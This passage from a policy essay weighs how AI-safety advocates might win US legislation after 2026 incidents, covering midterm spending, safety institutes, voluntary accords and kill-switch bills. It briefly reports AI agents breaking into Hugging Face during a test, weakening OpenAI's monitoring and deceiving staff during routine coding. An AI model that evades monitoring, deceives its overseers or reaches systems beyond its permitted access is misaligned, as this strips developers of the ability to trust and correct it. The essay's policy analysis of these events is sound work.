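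Most congressional inquiries had been promised but not begun. Democrats and outside groups signalled that in the new year they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. They also describe a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which more than two dozen members from both parties have joined. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to find out why and tell Congress. The caucus could be useful to an expert group because legislators could bring it technical questions on the day of an incident.

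Senate Democrats disagreed in November about how to organise their work on AI. John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, but several incoming chairs had their own bills and did not commit themselves, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

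After the Axios story about fears inside the laboratories, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, also wanted to pass his bill before the old Congress ended, but it was still in committee in late November. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order to shut one down could owe $20 million a day.

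In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it among the month's main developments in AI regulation. The call gives campaigners in those countries a commitment they can quote to ministers, although it is not a treaty.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees dominated spending on AI in the 2026 elections, though the totals depend on what each source counts. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stricter rules, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic.

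| What the source counted | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80 million (Public First Action) | $125 million (Leading the Future) |
| Spending, partly on the groups' own figures | More than $63 million (Public First) | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) |
| Spending that super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November | $44.4 million (including populist groups) | $27.9 million |

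The first row comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and the second from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) took the third from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. Her figure for the industry side looks too low, because Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone, according to TechCrunch's count in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and then spent millions more in the autumn. Official reports also leave out some of what nonprofit groups spend on issue advertisements.

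The contest that drew the most attention was the June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and he lost, which he blamed on AI "oligarchs". But Public First spent $15 million to help him, so his defeat is poor evidence that the industry's money decided the race. It may still have frightened other legislators who were considering similar laws.

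In November, ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won (59 per cent). Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48 (85 per cent), with two races uncalled, but it had given money to many candidates in safe seats. By Gage's count, the network entered three competitive general-election races on the Republican side and lost them all. One was a Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

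Party explains most of these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. All four of the Democrats whom Gage lists as Public First's candidates won, while four of its five Republicans lost. A third group of committees, which Gage calls AI populists, targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. (Gage counts 11 because two committees targeted the same senator.) But most were Republicans in a Democratic year, and she warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but this is only one race, and factors other than the populist group's money could have decided it.

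The evidence conflicts on how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the results as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

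Both findings can be true. People who are asked directly whether an issue mattered often say yes, even if they would not have named it themselves. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because they raise electricity bills. In Gage's count, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre in their town may not have a view on agents escaping from a test.

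HR NEWS relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The political professionals running them had money left over, but evidently did not think that advertising about AI would win a close race in November. The safety side did gain two new members who know the subject, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both led work on state AI laws.

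### Whether this is still an expert coalition

An expert coalition's influence rests mainly on knowledge and standing. Encode and ControlAI fit this definition, since they have small staffs and work mainly by drafting, briefing and persuading. Public First does not, because it is an electoral network with a large corporate donor. But the public may not see the difference, and the same people sometimes do both kinds of work. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also co-founded Public First.

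Anthropic's money creates a problem the Australian coalition never had. The company sells frontier models, and in October it filed to go public. Rules it can easily afford might burden smaller rivals much more. Opponents can therefore call a demand for audits a business strategy, whether or not the people making it believe in the danger.

Trump used a version of this argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and found it suspicious that AI leaders were doing so. But this can also make their warnings more credible, because a company usually loses by calling its own product dangerous. Anthropic told investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a filing, so the statement proves little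 about what Anthropic's managers expect. The leaked draft bill is better evidence, because the rules Anthropic wrote in private were weaker than the FRONTIER Act. This suggests that its commercial interests affected what it asked for.

The money may also be less useful than it looks. A rich group on one side attracted a rich group on the other, as Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected. Leading the Future and Public First together spent more than $100 million, and neither can show that it changed the membership of Congress much.

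The experts with the most standing are probably the researchers inside the companies. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, although it would force their employers to stop some of their work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. Like the atomic scientists of 1945, these people helped build what they warn about. But many of those who spoke to Axios did so anonymously, and an anonymous expert can't testify at a hearing.

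Small groups can protect their standing by publishing who funds them, refusing money from any company the law would regulate, and publicly criticising an ally's weak proposals, as Calvin did when he attacked Anthropic's draft. A group that refuses this money will be poorer, but it mainly needs a good draft and a person whom legislators believe, and neither costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Helping governments that have not passed a law

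In the Australian and English campaigns, experts helped explain a law after a government had committed to one. AI experts have started earlier, and already work with governments that test models and publish warnings but do not require companies to do much about them.

In 2023, Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier AI, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test models, sometimes before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies give it access by agreement, because no British law requires it.

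The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. About 100 experts write it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. It could serve the same purpose as the 1990 report of Australia's National Committee on Violence, which had little effect for six years but then saved ministers from having to order a new report.

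The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give it early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had since 2024. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. In October the institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They include limiting an agent's access to tools and networks, and keeping monitoring systems where the agent can't reach them.

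Experts have good reasons to help with all of this. A government that employs people who can test a model doesn't have to take a company's word for what the model does. If an opening comes, officials will already know which tests work and what an auditor should look for, and they can quickly write those details into a law. Experts who refuse to take part leave the work to people who know less or to the companies.

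The institutes are small, though. A federal funding package in January 2026 allowed up to $10 million for the American one (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), an eighth of what Public First Action raised. OpenAI's agreement with the institute did not stop an OpenAI agent from breaking into Hugging Face. A review before release can find a dangerous ability, but it does little about what a model does while the company is still training and testing it.

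An expert's presence can make a weak scheme look adequate. The New South Wales gun campaigners avoided this in 1995 by refusing to endorse the state's amnesty. Amodei was in a more awkward position on 29 September, when he signed the accord and told reporters the same day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Anyone arguing that the companies are already managing the risks can cite his signature and omit what he told reporters.

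Voluntary rules sometimes work. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that it had raised safety standards. But the companies obeyed it partly because a federal regulator could fine them or close a plant if they did not. The AI accord has no regulator behind it, though in July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an AI regulator modelled on the private, federally supervised body that polices American stockbrokers.

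Experts can help a government test models and explain the results while declining to say that a voluntary scheme is enough. Their position is stronger if they put that reservation in writing before the first press conference and say what the scheme lacks, which here is a legal duty to undergo the audit and publish its results.

### Whether a law can keep pace with the technology

Australia's 1996 laws took decades to weaken, but an AI law could become obsolete without anyone trying to undermine it. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices. Suppose a system costs $400 million to train today and the cost of training an equally capable one halves every year. After two years, a developer could train such a system for $100 million, and the act would not cover it.

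A law can avoid this by basing its duties on what a system can do, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. Someone then has to test each system, and the tests also go out of date. The usual solution is to let an agency revise the details, which makes the law more flexible but gives the president more influence over it, because he appoints the agency's leaders. An administration that thinks the danger is a hoax could leave the thresholds unchanged until they no longer covered any systems. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so companies have a better chance of overturning new rules in court.

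Patashnik's research suggests that giving some group a stake in the law can also protect it. Mandatory audits would create firms that earn money from them, and those firms would lobby to keep the requirement. But a group can profit from a law and still oppose it. Australia's 1996 gun laws gave shooting clubs an income, which the clubs used to fight those laws. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay might want to keep the audits but make them easy to pass.

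AI laws face a harder problem than gun laws did. Officials in 1996 knew how to destroy rifles, but Mills reports that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced AI models. A law can order a company to publish a plan, report an incident or hire an auditor, because companies know how to do those things. If it orders them to keep a system under control and nobody knows how, it amounts to either a ban or a promise that nobody can check. OpenAI's report of agents weakening its monitoring shows why a requirement to have an off switch might be difficult to verify.

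A coalition that wins an AI law should therefore expect to need another law within a few years. A fixed date for reviewing the first law's thresholds would help.

### The case that the sequence transfers

The first three stages have partly worked. Legislators had drafts ready before the July break-in and introduced them within days of OpenAI's admission. The main obstacles after that were the calendar and the Republican leadership, and the election has removed one and weakened the other. Lieu will help set the House's agenda, and Wiener and Rutinel will be members. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who has chaired the Senate's commerce committee, said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

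AI groups may also get more chances than gun campaigners did. Massacres are rare, and the Australian campaigners could not know when the next would come. AI companies disclosed new incidents in July, September and October. If that continues, a group that misses one opening may have to wait months rather than years for another. Some dates are also known in advance. The new Congress meets in January, and Clayton's report is due soon afterwards.

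A minimum demand has supporters on both sides. The companies accepted outside audits in an accord the president signed, so they would find it awkward to tell Congress that audits are impossible. A coalition could ask for a short law that made the accord's four steps legal duties and added incident reports. It could cite the accord's sentence about codifying the steps. This would be much less than Sanders wants, but it might be achievable under a president who dislikes regulation.

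### The case that it does not

Howard wanted the gun laws, but Trump, who can veto a bill, said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In Baumgartner's sample of lobbying issues, reforms rarely passed when the president's administration defended existing policy. Sanders says in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) that Trump might still be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

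A national AI law also can't achieve as much alone as a national gun law can. Australia's ban on semi-automatic rifles made Australians safer from shootings, whatever other countries did. An American AI law would not bind a Chinese developer, and software crosses borders easily. Trump describes the competition with China as a race with one winner, so opponents of almost any safety rule can say it would help China win. Supporters can answer that most of the leading companies are American and that a rule against careless testing need not slow research much. A halt to development would be far harder to defend against this objection.

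Some critics doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology. They think people will keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and computer security. They warn that trying to prevent a catastrophe through drastic measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to recover from accidents.

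They wrote before the 2026 incidents, but a sceptic could fit most of those incidents into the same argument. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off and told the models to attempt advanced attacks. Anthropic's first cases came from a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet. On this reading, the companies were careless with a dangerous tool, and courts and existing computer-crime laws can deal with that.

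The October disclosures are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's agents deceived staff while doing routine coding. The disclosures are evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that such systems could cause human extinction. A campaign that presents them as proof of that danger risks losing the support of officials who check the evidence.

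A law passed in a hurry could do harm even if the risk is real. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A loosely worded mandate could require that, though the Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all such software.

A more serious objection is that a government with the power to shut down any large AI system could use that power against a company it disliked, or threaten to. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Critics from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, which the administration lifted by the end of the month. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

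Drafters can reduce this danger by defining the emergency narrowly, requiring a judge to approve the order within days, and making it expire unless the government renews it. Anthropic's draft sent the decision to a court from the start, which safety advocates criticised as too slow and too weak. Groups that want a shutdown power will have to settle that disagreement, preferably before the next incident.
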